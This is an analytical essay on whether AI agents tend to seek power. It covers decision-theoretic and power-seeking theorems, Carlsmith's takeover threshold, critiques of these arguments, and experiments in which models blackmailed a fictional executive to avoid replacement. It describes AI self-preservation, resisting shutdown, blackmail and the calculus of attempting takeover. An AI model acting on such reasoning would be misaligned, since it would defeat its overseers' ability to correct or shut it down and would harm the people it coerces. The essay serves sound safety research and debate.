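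It is also questionable whether we should treat an AI system's goals as if they were chosen at random. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts don't form a working car, but it would be silly to conclude that a particular car probably won't work, because someone put its parts together for a purpose. Developers train AI systems for purposes too. Gallow thinks it is fair to object that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have any other possible desire, but he grants Bostrom the assumption of randomly chosen goals for the sake of argument.

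### A floor of one in four

When there are three or more acts, they need not be equally likely to come out best, even though any two of them are equally likely to beat each other. Suppose our probabilities for every D(W) follow the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The standard deviation of the expected utility of act A is then

σ × √(Σ P_A(W)²)

The standard deviation of an act's expected utility is σ if the act leads to one world for certain. It is about 0.71σ if the act has a fifty-fifty chance of leading to either of two worlds, because the utilities of the two worlds tend to average out. An act with more predictable results is therefore more likely to have an extreme expected utility, and so more likely to be either the best act or the worst. This is the first of the three biases Gallow finds, a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. The bias can be weak. In one of his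 examples, the three acts have chances of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent of being the best.

Gallow also proves that if the agent has n acts to choose from, the chance that it chooses any given one is at least

1 / 2^(n−1)

The proof starts from the fact that act A has a one-half chance of beating each rival. If A has beaten one rival, that is some evidence that A has a high expected utility, so its chance of beating the next is at least one half. A has n − 1 rivals, so its chance of beating them all is at least (1/2)^(n − 1), which is 25 per cent with three acts and 12.5 per cent with four.

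Suppose an AI system can comply with its operators, stall, or seize power. If the results of all three are equally unpredictable and the bell-curve assumption holds, the system has a one-in-three chance of seizing power, which is too low to support a forecast that it probably will. But even without the bell-curve assumption, and however unpredictable the results of seizing power are, the chance is at least one in four. That is high enough to justify a warning, just as a one-in-four chance of a crash is reason enough not to board a plane.

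We shouldn't take the 25 per cent seriously as an estimate of risk either, because it depends on how we list the acts in Gallow's theorem, and we can change the list without changing the system. If we divide the harmless behaviour more finely, so that there are 21 acts in all, the lower bound on the chance of seizing power falls to less than one in a million. If we instead divide seizing power into five methods, keep complying and stalling as they were, and assume all seven acts leave equally much to chance, the chance that the system seizes power by some method rises to five in seven. The numbers change this much because the third condition treats the five methods as if they had nothing in common, when an agent that likes one way of seizing power will probably like some of the others.

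So the bound supports only the conclusion that not knowing what an agent wants gives us no reason either to expect it to seize power or to be confident that it won't. It doesn't support a numerical probability of power-seeking.

### Keeping options and keeping goals

A single choice is a poor test of instrumental convergence, since instrumental goals matter mainly because they put an agent in a better position later. Gallow then considers sequences of choices, where he finds the other two biases.

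One tendency is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent is offered a different prize on each of ten days. The game ends when it takes one, and it must take the tenth if it gets that far. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a nine-in-ten chance that it turns down the first and waits. This holds whether the agent commits to a whole plan at the start or works backwards from what it expects to choose later.

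The other is towards keeping its present desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or change them in a way that makes it certain to choose a. Changing its desires leads to one possible world, while keeping them lets it choose the better of two others. If each of the three worlds is equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps its desires two times out of three.

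Gallow thinks these biases give little support to Bostrom's conclusion. An agent that likes having more choices won't necessarily protect itself. If the safe option ends the game, and surviving a round of Russian roulette gives the agent another choice between safety and roulette, the bias favours roulette. Getting rid of humans wouldn't obviously leave an agent with more choices either, since other agents tend to force decisions on it. A bias towards leaving less to chance may not favour self-enhancement, because an agent that makes itself more intelligent may find it harder to predict what it will do next.

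Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. An agent might refuse to let people shut it down if they intended to change its desires, but people might also help it satisfy its desires. And an act can be more likely than its alternatives but still unlikely. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains "grains of truth" but is mostly false. He thinks understanding the danger requires careful empirical work on which desires, if any, AI systems will have.

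Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, challenge goal preservation, the item on the list that Gallow finds most plausible. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to the ends you have, from ends-rationality, which is choosing your ends for good reasons. Only means-rationality matters to instrumental convergence, and they argue that it doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. When an agent abandons a goal, it isn't failing to take a required means to any goal it still has. For example, an agent that switches from wanting to fetch coffee to wanting to fetch tea isn't neglecting its coffee goal, because it no longer has one.

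The obvious reply is that the agent decides whether to accept the retraining while it still wants coffee. If it wants its owner to have coffee tomorrow and can predict that it will bring tea after retraining, then accepting has a lower expected utility given its current goals. Gallow's calculation works this way. In a comment on *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one reader called the dispute a debate over words. This reader said the agents to fear are those that want something the way Gandhi wants to avoid murder. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, and it hardly matters whether we call the refusal a requirement of means-rationality. A forecaster only needs to show that agents will in fact guard their goals, and an agent that cares about tomorrow's coffee has a motive to do so.

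### Power as a wider menu

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that agents seek power by default. To make the idea precise, he counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. A lottery here is a set of probabilities for the possible final outcomes, such as a 70 per cent chance of coffee and a 30 per cent chance of tea. This definition of power does not depend on what the agent wants. In most earlier theorems about optimal policies, the agent maximises rewards that add up over time, but Tarsney allows any preferences over final outcomes.

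Like Gallow, he draws the agent's utilities at random, but he makes different assumptions. The method of drawing must treat all outcomes alike, must not rule out any pattern of utilities, and must have zero probability of producing an agent indifferent to everything. The utilities of different outcomes need not be independent. He then defines three strengths of convergence for an agent choosing between two positions, one of which gives it more power. Power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. Each kind of convergence must hold for every method of drawing that meets his conditions.

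Which of these is true depends on what we mean by a wider range.

| Notion of power | When one position gives more power than another | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers every lottery the other offers, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | It extends beyond the other's lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | It would offer all the other's lotteries, and more, if we swapped some outcomes around | Weak |
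| Permuted interiority | It would extend beyond the other's lotteries in every direction if we swapped some outcomes around | Strict |

Suppose an agent can go to a café that serves only tea or to one that serves tea and coffee. If agents' preferences are random, half prefer coffee and go to the café that serves both. The other half prefer tea, which they can get at either, so they choose a café at random. In all, 75 per cent choose the café with the wider menu. That menu includes everything on the other one, and this inclusion makes power, in the sense of having more options, likely but not certain to be chosen.

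Interiority is more demanding. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and an agent in a weak position can give any one of them a 50 per cent chance, leaving 25 per cent for each of the others. In a strong position, it can give any one an 80 per cent chance, leaving 10 per cent for each of the others. Any agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes does better in the strong position, and would accept at least a small sacrifice or risk to get there. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may sometimes improve an agent's position in this way.

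Tarsney also argues that survival usually gives an agent more power than death, because a living agent can still choose to do nothing, as a dead one must, but has other options too. Similar reasoning applies to free information, since an agent can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway. He acknowledges that both arguments involve some idealisation.

Gallow had objected that power is trivially useful if it means an ability without costs. Tarsney grants that his results on inclusion and interiority are elementary, but points out that they bear on whether an agent would accept costs to gain power. An agent will run a risk to gain power only if it strictly prefers having it, and his results show when a random agent might have that preference and when it certainly will.

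Tarsney and Gallow differ less about power than about what counts as part of an outcome. In the café example, tea has to count as the same outcome wherever the agent drinks it. In Gallow's detailed worlds, tea at one café is a different outcome from tea at the other, so neither menu includes the other. Tarsney recognises that agents may care about their own actions in this way. An agent might hate seeking power so much that it would never do it, and he thinks this rules out absolute convergence. But if we know nothing about an agent, it is as likely to be attracted to seeking power as averse to it, so he thinks agents might still seek power more often than not. Gallow's example with ten prizes supports this, since the agent usually waits even though every prize is a different world.

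### Two agents that want different kinds of power

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither position offers everything the other does. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of such positions, such as one that averages how well the agent could bring about each possible event, can predict for every pair which position a random agent is more likely to choose. For some pairs, we can't make that prediction without knowing more about how the agent's utilities were drawn.

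His proof works for three or more outcomes. Suppose there are three, and an agent must choose between two kinds of power. A veto lets it rule out one outcome, which leaves the other two with a probability of one half each. A boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to three fifths, which leaves the other two with one fifth each.

An agent that is easy to please gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the other two a utility of 1. With a veto, it rules out the bad outcome and has an expected utility of 1. With a boost, its expected utility is 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the other two a utility of 0. With a veto, it can rule out only one of the two bad outcomes, so its expected utility is 1/2. With a boost, its expected utility is 3/5.

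| Agent | Utilities | Veto | Boost | Absolute power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |

A random agent will almost certainly choose the veto if nearly all the agents we might draw are easy to please, and the boost if nearly all are hard to please. Either population can treat every outcome alike as a whole, because we can vary which outcome is the odd one out from agent to agent. So whichever option we rank higher, we will make the wrong prediction about one of the populations. We could avoid this by learning whether an agent is easy to please, but then we would no longer be predicting its behaviour in ignorance of its goals.

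Prediction becomes easier when an agent can gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than that. The hard-to-please agent would exchange a boost for a chance at absolute power, accepting up to a 40 per cent chance of failure if failing meant one of the outcomes it values at 0. The easy-to-please agent would lose nothing by gaining absolute power, but if it already has a veto, it would gain nothing from it and so wouldn't accept any loss to get it. Since expected utility changes smoothly as the available lotteries change, near-absolute power is nearly as attractive as absolute power.

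Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, unless their prospects without it are already very good or the downsides of seeking it are very large. It may not be very informative about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful have rivals and seeking power means giving up other things, such as a quiet private life.

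Even absolute power in this sense needn't reduce anyone else's power. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept whatever toppings any of the others suggests, so that each has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and refuse to defer, one agent's power does limit another's, but Tarsney leaves to future work the question of when a power-seeking agent will also try to disempower others. Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit depends on the answer.

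### What an agent stands to lose

Tarsney observes that a 50% chance of power-seeking by the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. He thinks the most interesting question is how likely such an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would be very bad for it. We can't calculate that without some idea of what the agent values, but Carlsmith's framework shows which values matter.

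He simplifies the agent's decision to a choice between its favourite takeover plan and its best harmless alternative. Let S be the value it places on a successful takeover, after allowing for anything it would dislike doing on the way. Let F be the value of a failed attempt, C the value of complying, and p the chance of success. Assuming it prefers success to failure, it attempts a takeover only if

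p × S + (1 − p) × F > C

or, rearranged,

p > (C − F) / (S − F)

Suppose an agent values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0 and compliance at 0.6. It will attempt a takeover only if it thinks its chance of success is above 60 per cent. At 50 per cent, the attempt has an expected value of 0.5, so the agent complies even though it values a successful takeover more than compliance.

Small changes to the agent's circumstances or motives can change the threshold a lot. If failure is worth −1 instead of 0, because people would retrain the agent to work against everything it values, the threshold rises from 60 to 80 per cent. It also rises to 80 per cent if failure is still worth 0 but the agent dislikes deceiving people enough to reduce the value of success to 0.75. If that dislike reduces the value of success to 0.55, the agent would not attempt a takeover even if it were certain to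 succeed.

An agent that takes over the world to make sure it has really made its paperclips, as in Bostrom's example, can lower its chance of success by doing so. If an agent whose goal is to make a single paperclip is 99.9 per cent sure it has made one, complying gives it a 99.9 per cent chance of success. A takeover that would remove all doubt, but had a 1 per cent chance of ending with the agent shut down and its paperclip destroyed, would give it only a 99 per cent chance. Carlsmith suggests that similar objections apply to the slogan "can't fetch the coffee if you're not god emperor".

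Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI takeover avoid these trade-offs by assuming that the AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. The agent then has almost no reason to fear failure. If it has an inhibition about lying, it can probably find a route to power that doesn't involve anything it regards as lying. In his 2025 restatement of the framework, he says these arguments then need only very weak forms of instrumental convergence. The agent has to value having taken over only slightly more than the best alternative. Even if compliance is worth 0.99, it will attempt a takeover that is worth 1 and almost certain to work.

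Carlsmith finds this situation extremely scary, and thinks many sceptics would be more worried if they really imagined it. But even an agent that is sure to succeed might not want the result. You might like to be given a peaceful and flourishing kingdom, but not want to take it if the only way to do so would reduce it to a nuclear wasteland. An agent may also care about several things. If you wanted to make one paperclip and to spend the next week with your family, you wouldn't leave them and spend a month conquering the world just to be slightly more certain of making the paperclip.

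For agents that can't take over so easily, he thinks developers can try to prevent an attempt either by changing what the agent wants or by changing its options, for example by making success less likely or compliance more rewarding. He compares this to crime, which people try to prevent both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. An employee with a fifty-fifty chance of successfully stealing ten million dollars might decide against it because she likes her job, hates the thought of life on the run or believes that stealing is wrong, and none of these reasons needs to be decisive on its own.

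How much this reassures us depends largely on C, the value an AI places on complying. In the comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, one reader argued that an AI with unusual values could do quite well without a takeover. It could sell its labour, save its earnings and buy a huge number of paperclips, whereas a violent takeover would be expensive and might fail. Another reader expected such an AI to share almost no values with us, and so to see hardly any value in the best harmless alternative. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, an agent will attempt a takeover when its chance of success is greater than C, which means above 95 per cent if C is 0.95 but above only 5 per cent if C is 0.05.

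## Do the power-seeking theorems predict how AI systems will behave?

Carlsmith's threshold depends on how much an agent values compliance, success and failure, and nobody knows those values for a system that doesn't exist yet. One way around this is to consider every possible assignment of values and count how many would lead an agent to keep itself running. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) does this for a simple kind of mathematical world. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, and most later power-seeking theorems build on its model.

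### Three ways for a robot to end its day

The model is a Markov decision process, the kind Russell used for his coffee robot. It has a finite set of states and a set of actions, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. A reward function assigns every state a number, which the agent receives at each step it spends there. A reward that comes one step later counts γ times as much, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1, so a higher γ means a more patient agent. A policy assigns an action to every state, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

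Suppose a robot can either shut down permanently or enter a corridor that leads to a kitchen and a library. Once it enters either room, it stays there permanently. The robot is so patient (γ is so close to 1) that only the reward of its final state matters. Suppose the three final states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, which gives six possible assignments.

| Off | Kitchen | Library | Best choice |
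|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases, or two thirds. The probability is also two thirds if we draw the three rewards independently from the same range, since each final state is then equally likely to have the highest reward.

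Turner and colleagues call the different ways of dealing the same rewards out to the states permutations. In their sense, staying on is better for "most" reward functions if, whatever rewards we start with,

number of permutations that favour staying on ≥ number that favour shutting down

"Most" here means at least half. The proof pairs each reward assignment that favours shutdown with one that doesn't. If being off has the highest reward, swapping that reward with the kitchen's gives the kitchen the highest reward, so the robot stays on. Swapping with the library's reward also works, so each such assignment has two partners in this example.

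Turner and Prasad Tadepalli strengthened the result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They showed that at least three quarters of the permutations favour avoiding shutdown in the original paper's small world, which has one shutdown state and three other states where the agent can stay for good. They suggested that perhaps only one reward function in a million favours dying immediately in Pac-Man, where a player who stays alive can reach thousands of endings.

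"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" showed that the agent needn't choose optimally for the result to hold. It is enough that changing the agent's rewards can turn its choice away from shutdown, a property the paper calls retargetability. Even an agent that thinks of a few plans at random and picks the best can have this property.

### Power as an average

To connect staying on with power, Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

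POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward an agent can collect from state s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in that state now, because the agent can no longer change it. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front turns a total over time into an average per step.

If each reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, a robot that is off has a power of 1/2, because it can only get the reward for being off, which averages 1/2. A robot in the corridor has a power of 2/3, because it can pick the better of two rooms, and the higher of two such rewards averages 2/3. With n rooms to choose from, its power is n/(n + 1).

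These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If we include only those that reward being off, the off state has the greatest possible power. To avoid choosing which to include, Turner and colleagues count permutations here too, and prove that for most of them, states with more options have more power.

However, an agent with random rewards won't always go where it has more power. In one of the researchers' small worlds, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first action is optimal only one time in three, because gaining the extra power is a detour for most of the goals the agent might have. The formula also counts options the agent could never find. In this sense you have the power to win the lottery, since some ticket you could buy would win. For agents with limited knowledge, the researchers offer a variant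 that uses the best policy the agent knows about.

In their discussion, Turner and colleagues go from the mathematics to a forecast that very patient optimal agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They also conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others. But they say they haven't proved that superintelligent agents will seek power, and they note that we know something about an AI system's reward function before we see it, because designers usually try to specify a good one. Turner (2022) was bolder in the abstract of his thesis, where he wrote that since most agent goals conflict with ours, an agent "would very probably resist correction".

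### From shutdown to takeover

Thorstad makes three objections to using the theorem as an argument for AI takeover, one of which he calls premise shifting. The argument for takeover needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would pursue a goal so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. But the theorem is about shutdown, and he thinks it most naturally supports the premise that an agent already pursuing such a goal would resist being switched off. That would answer someone who says we can always switch a dangerous AI off, but it gives us no reason to think the AI would be dangerous in the first place.

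Thorstad considers two ways to close the gap. One is to argue that an agent that wants to keep its options open will take all the resources it can, partly so that people can't use them to limit its options. He replies with Gallow's point that getting rid of humans wouldn't necessarily give an agent more options. An agent can also value having options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe.

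The other way is to point out that the theorem is about power, which is also what the argument for takeover is about. But in Turner and colleagues' sense, an agent has power if it is well placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are, so even an agent that wants to save the whales will seek power.

Thorstad is right about the gap, and Turner and colleagues admit that they don't yet formally understand when or why agents that seek power in their sense tend to disempower others. But premise shifting is a better objection to forecasts of takeover than to forecasts of power-seeking. A robot that stays on when its owner wants it off is already seeking power, and people would like to be able to rely on the off switch as a safeguard.

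An older theorem comes closer to predicting disempowerment, but it needs stronger assumptions to do so. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, discusses a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which a superintelligent agent divides resources among the regions of a universe. The agent is willing to drain a region it is indifferent to, and prefers to if it can use the resources better elsewhere. This would be terrible for anyone living there, but it follows only because the model assumes the agent doesn't care about them, and that indifference is a large part of what a forecaster has to show. As Tarsney says, results that rest on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment can give "only limited support" to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations.

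### Counting sheep

Thorstad's objection from threat durability is that we needn't worry much about a threat that is easy to fix. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that are each a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. An agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

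In the robot example, we can leave the kitchen and library unchanged and replace the single off state with four Dreamland states, in which the robot counts white, black, brown or spotted sheep. Each of the six final states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and four of them are in Dreamland. Two thirds of the assignments therefore favour entering Dreamland, whereas only one third favoured shutting down. With k kinds of sheep the share is k/(k + 2), so 198 kinds would bring it to 99 per cent.

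Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, we can deal with the threat by telling agents about Dreamland. If they say that a sophisticated agent would recognize that these states are similar and value them similarly, they give up the kind of counting that led them to expect agents to avoid shutdown.

A defender could accept the second half of the dilemma and explain why the states are alike. The agents people worry about want things in the outside world. If a robot wants its owner to have coffee, nothing that happens in Dreamland will achieve that, so we should expect the robot to treat Dreamland like being switched off. This is a good reason to doubt that Dreamland would work. But it relies on knowing something about the robot's goal, and if we use that knowledge, we should also use whatever else we know about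 what the robot was built to want.

Gallow's lower bound had a similar weakness, because the odds changed when we divided the same behaviour into more acts. Counting is also no better a way to show that agents will be content with sheep than to show that they will avoid shutdown.

### The values an agent could easily have had

The most fundamental objection is the one Thorstad calls the motivational inertness of involution. An involution is a permutation that only swaps pairs. Suppose a robot's actual values favour shutting down. The theorem shows that most permutations of those values favour staying on, but the robot acts on the values it has. Thorstad thinks the permutations matter only if the robot could easily have ended up with one of them. In that case, we are lucky that it favours shutdown and shouldn't expect the same luck with the next robot.

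He tests this on himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swap the numbers, we get a man who would rather rob her. It doesn't follow that he could easily have been that man, even with different parents and a different upbringing. Now suppose we add blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four acts, 18 rank a crime highest. Adding the two crimes has raised that share from one half to three quarters, but he is hardly more likely to commit a crime.

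Thorstad's 2024 paper makes a related complaint, which he calls designer neutrality. Turner and colleagues assume almost nothing about the people who build the agents. But we want to know what will happen given the choices designers will actually make, and a theorem that leaves those choices out shows at most that designers should use some judgement. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice.

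This objection weakens the case for expecting power-seeking, but it doesn't show that training will give agents good values. Thorstad goes further at one point, arguing that a superintelligence would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude reliably that eliminating itself would be better than disempowering humanity. That may be true, but the superintelligence would also have to act on that conclusion. His own example is reassuring mainly because his upbringing shaped what he wants as well as what he knows, and because robbing old ladies is the sort of thing upbringings cover. AI systems may face choices unlike any in their training.

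### Goals that training leaves open

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), the DeepMind researchers Krakovna and Kramar start from choices of this kind. They accept that training shapes an agent's goals, so they count only the reward functions for which everything the agent did in training was optimal, rather than every possible reward function. They call this smaller set the training-compatible goal set.

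They illustrate the idea with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin at the end of each level. The agent's behavior in training fit two possible goals, getting the coin and reaching the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran to the end of the level instead of going to the coin.

Krakovna and Kramar then suppose that the agent finds itself in a state it never visited in training. One action shuts it down, and the others lead to further states it has never visited. Because training gave it no rewards in any of these states, we can swap their rewards without leaving the training-compatible set, and the swapping proof works again. An agent collects the reward for being shut down only once, but it can return to some other states again and again. Suppose it can reach one of these in three steps and stay there. If γ is 0.9, all its future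 visits together are worth

0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 + … = 8.1

visits on the next step. If being shut down is worth 10, the lasting state is worth 1 and nothing else is worth anything, the agent shuts down, because 10 is more than 8.1. If we swap the two rewards, shutting down is worth 1 and staying on is worth 81. With n such lasting states, each goal that favours shutdown has n partners that don't, so at least

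n / (n + 1)

of the training-compatible goals in the count favour avoiding shutdown. That is two thirds if there are two lasting states and 99 per cent if there are 99.

This answers part of Thorstad's objection, because the permutations now have to agree with what the agent did in training. But Krakovna and Kramar list several assumptions that they would like others to relax or test:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
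- Training picks that goal at random from the training-compatible set.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No reward is negative.
- The agent is patient enough.
- It can't get from the new state to any state it visited in training.

The assumption that rewards can't be negative matters more than it may seem to, because it means an agent never gains by stopping. An agent that lost a point for every minute it ran might score higher by shutting down, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. The assumption that the agent can't return to any familiar state is also strong. A coffee robot in a new office will still find cups and a kettle, and its training will have had some effect on how it treats them.

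Random selection is the hardest assumption to accept, and CoinRun is evidence against it. The training-compatible set includes many more goals than the two we naturally think of, such as wanting the coin in the training levels and wanting to jump on the spot in all others. An agent with a goal drawn at random from this set would probably do something bizarre in a new level. The real agent did something wrong but closely related to its training. So training left the goal open in one respect, but the selection was far from random.

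*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override as a disadvantage to AI agents, similarly argues that Krakovna and Kramar's result moves the idealisation from optimality to training-compatibility "rather than discharging it". The paper still says that researchers have proved or measured power-seeking wherever proof and measurement are currently possible, but that it is an open empirical question whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a disadvantage.

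### Turner's later view

Turner has since severely criticized how people use his theorems. He thinks his first paper makes the basic mistake of treating reward as what a trained agent wants. In reinforcement learning, developers use reward to adjust a network, and it mainly controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network. This doesn't guarantee that the network will care about reward. A robot rewarded for clean cups might come to care about cups or about pleasing its owner, or it might just have a habit of washing up. If so, we can't learn what trained robots will want by permuting reward functions and working out what is optimal for each. He thinks the mistake is less serious in his second paper, because that paper also covers agents that aren't optimal.

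Turner also regrets focusing on optimal policies. A critic had told him that it was misguided to think about them at all. The critic pointed out that the best possible arrangement of human neurons for reproduction would probably have us born knowing enormous amounts, which doesn't help predict what people do. Turner disagreed at the time, but later wrote that the critic had been right and that ignoring the advice had made his work much less useful. He says he misdirected thousands of hours to proving power-seeking theorems.

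He objects more generally to the inference from "most goals that fit the training have this property" to "training will probably produce a system with this property". He discusses a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and the number of functions that get all 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions get nearly every other sum wrong. If training picked among them at random, the network would be useless on new sums, but networks like this do learn to add numbers they haven't seen. The same reasoning counts against Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training picks a goal at random.

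The addition example doesn't show that training picks goals we would like. A network that has learnt to add has found a simple pattern in its examples, but running to the end of the level is a simple pattern too. Turner says he isn't arguing that AI is easy to make safe. He rejects the idea that developers will get scheming systems merely by making language models larger and training them lightly to be helpful. But he sets aside systems that people purposely train to act on their own, and he worries about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects. Developers now do this routinely. His relative optimism about language models doesn't extend to these agents, though his criticism of counting still applies.

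He still thinks the theorems reveal something interesting about agents that choose plans by their outcomes, such as the number of paperclips produced. For such agents, keeping options open still serves many different goals. The question is how often training produces agents like that, and with which goals.

### What would make the count a forecast

We can write the missing premise into the calculation. If a trained system has exactly one of a list of goals and acts on it, then

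P(stays on) = Σ P(training produces goal g) × F(g)

where F(g) is 1 if goal g favours staying on and 0 if it favours shutting down. The theorems tell us about F. They don't tell us how likely training is to produce each goal.

Turner and colleagues' theorem is true in all three of the following cases, but the probability that the robot stays on differs widely between them. In the robot example, two of the six assignments favour shutting down. If training is equally likely to produce any of the six, the robot stays on with a probability of two thirds. If training makes each of those two assignments 18 times as likely as each of the other four, the probability falls to 4/(4 + 36), or 10 per cent. Developers who reward an agent for getting past obstacles might instead make each of the other four 18 times as likely as each of those two, and the probability would then be 72/74, or about 97 per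 cent.

Even an enormous majority of goals is little guide to what training will produce, unless we also know how much more likely training is to produce some goals than others. A million-to-one majority is much harder to outweigh than a two-to-one majority, but in the addition example, training overcame odds vastly worse than a million to one.

The safety researcher Evan Hubinger has said that his own counting arguments count the settings of a network's internal parameters instead. Those are better to count because training adjusts the parameters, and far more settings may produce one kind of behaviour than another. Turner agrees that this would be better but doesn't think anyone understands networks well enough to do it.

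Krakovna and Kramar's model supports the warning better than it supports the forecast. An agent that behaved perfectly in training could have any of several goals, some of which would lead it to avoid shutdown in a new situation. A developer needs evidence beyond good behaviour in training to rule those goals out, because all of them would have produced that behaviour.

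## What has the behaviour of AI systems shown so far?

Researchers can test how trained agents behave, even though theorems can't establish which goals training will give them. Since 2025 researchers have published experiments in which AI models resisted shutdown or blackmailed people to avoid it. In July 2026, some agents also did alarming things to real people and companies without any researcher having scripted the behaviour. What this evidence supports depends on whether we read instrumental convergence as a forecast or as a warning.

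### One bad run and a thousand good ones

To support the forecast, we need to know how often capable agents seek power across ordinary tasks, not just in scenarios built to provoke them. We also need a reason to think the motive will carry over from one task to the next. If a coffee agent disables its off switch because it misread a memo, we can't infer much about what agents would do in offices where the memos are clearer.

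The warning needs much less evidence than the forecast. One credible case shows that people would have been wrong to rule out power-seeking, and someone can accept the warning without any cases.

Good behaviour also affects the two readings differently. Suppose an agent has the same chance p of misbehaving in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it behaves well in all n trials is

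(1 − p)^n

If the forecast is that agents will misbehave more than half the time, five clean trials are already evidence against it, since 0.5^5 is about 3 per cent. After a thousand clean trials, we can be fairly confident that the probability of misbehaviour per trial is below 0.3 per cent, because 0.997^1000 is about 5 per cent. But to be equally confident that it is below one in a million, we would need about three million clean trials, and the result would apply only to the conditions tested.

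The warning is hard to refute, but evidence can weaken it. Researchers might show that an alarming case had a fairly innocent cause, or that capable agents don't seek power in many situations where it would help them and they don't suspect a test. Someone whose confidence in the warning wouldn't drop after either finding shouldn't treat the alarming cases as important evidence, since she would hold the same view without them.

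In each case, the agent may have sought power as a means, narrowly pursued a score, or been confused about its instructions, and more than one of these explanations may apply. An agent that breaks into a computer to pass a test has sought power as a means, but this supports a general forecast only if many other tasks would give agents similar reasons to seek power.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

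In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a test of 16 models from several companies. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that could read a fictional company's emails and send its own. In the main version, the researchers instructed Alex to serve American interests. Alex then read emails showing that the company was adopting a more global strategy, and that an executive called Kyle was about to replace Alex with a model that shared the new aims. The emails also showed that Kyle was having an affair.

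Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent. The rate was 15 per cent for GPT-4o and 9 per cent for Qwen3. Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed him with this prompt, but did so in 12 per cent of runs after a small addition to it.

Nobody had told the models to blackmail anyone. In an earlier demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 listed its options and wrote that accepting replacement would mean failing its core mission. Omohundro's chess robot would resist being turned off for the same reason, since it can't play good chess when it is off. If the written reasoning reflects what caused the behaviour, the model was seeking power as a means to its mission.

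When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over strategy, no model misbehaved. The conflict alone could cause harmful behaviour, so self-preservation can't explain all of it. The threat alone could also cause it, even though the model in that version had no assigned goal and its replacement was described simply as an improvement. That result is harder to explain as the model following an instruction too strictly.

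The rates are weak evidence about ordinary work, however. The researchers said they had forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm" (Fortune, 2025). The emails implied that colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, that the board was out of reach, and that his likely successors agreed with him. This made the best harmless alternative worth very little, so under Carlsmith's threshold even a small chance of success could justify the attempt. Anthropic found that models generally preferred ethical means when they had them, and it knew of no similar case in real use.

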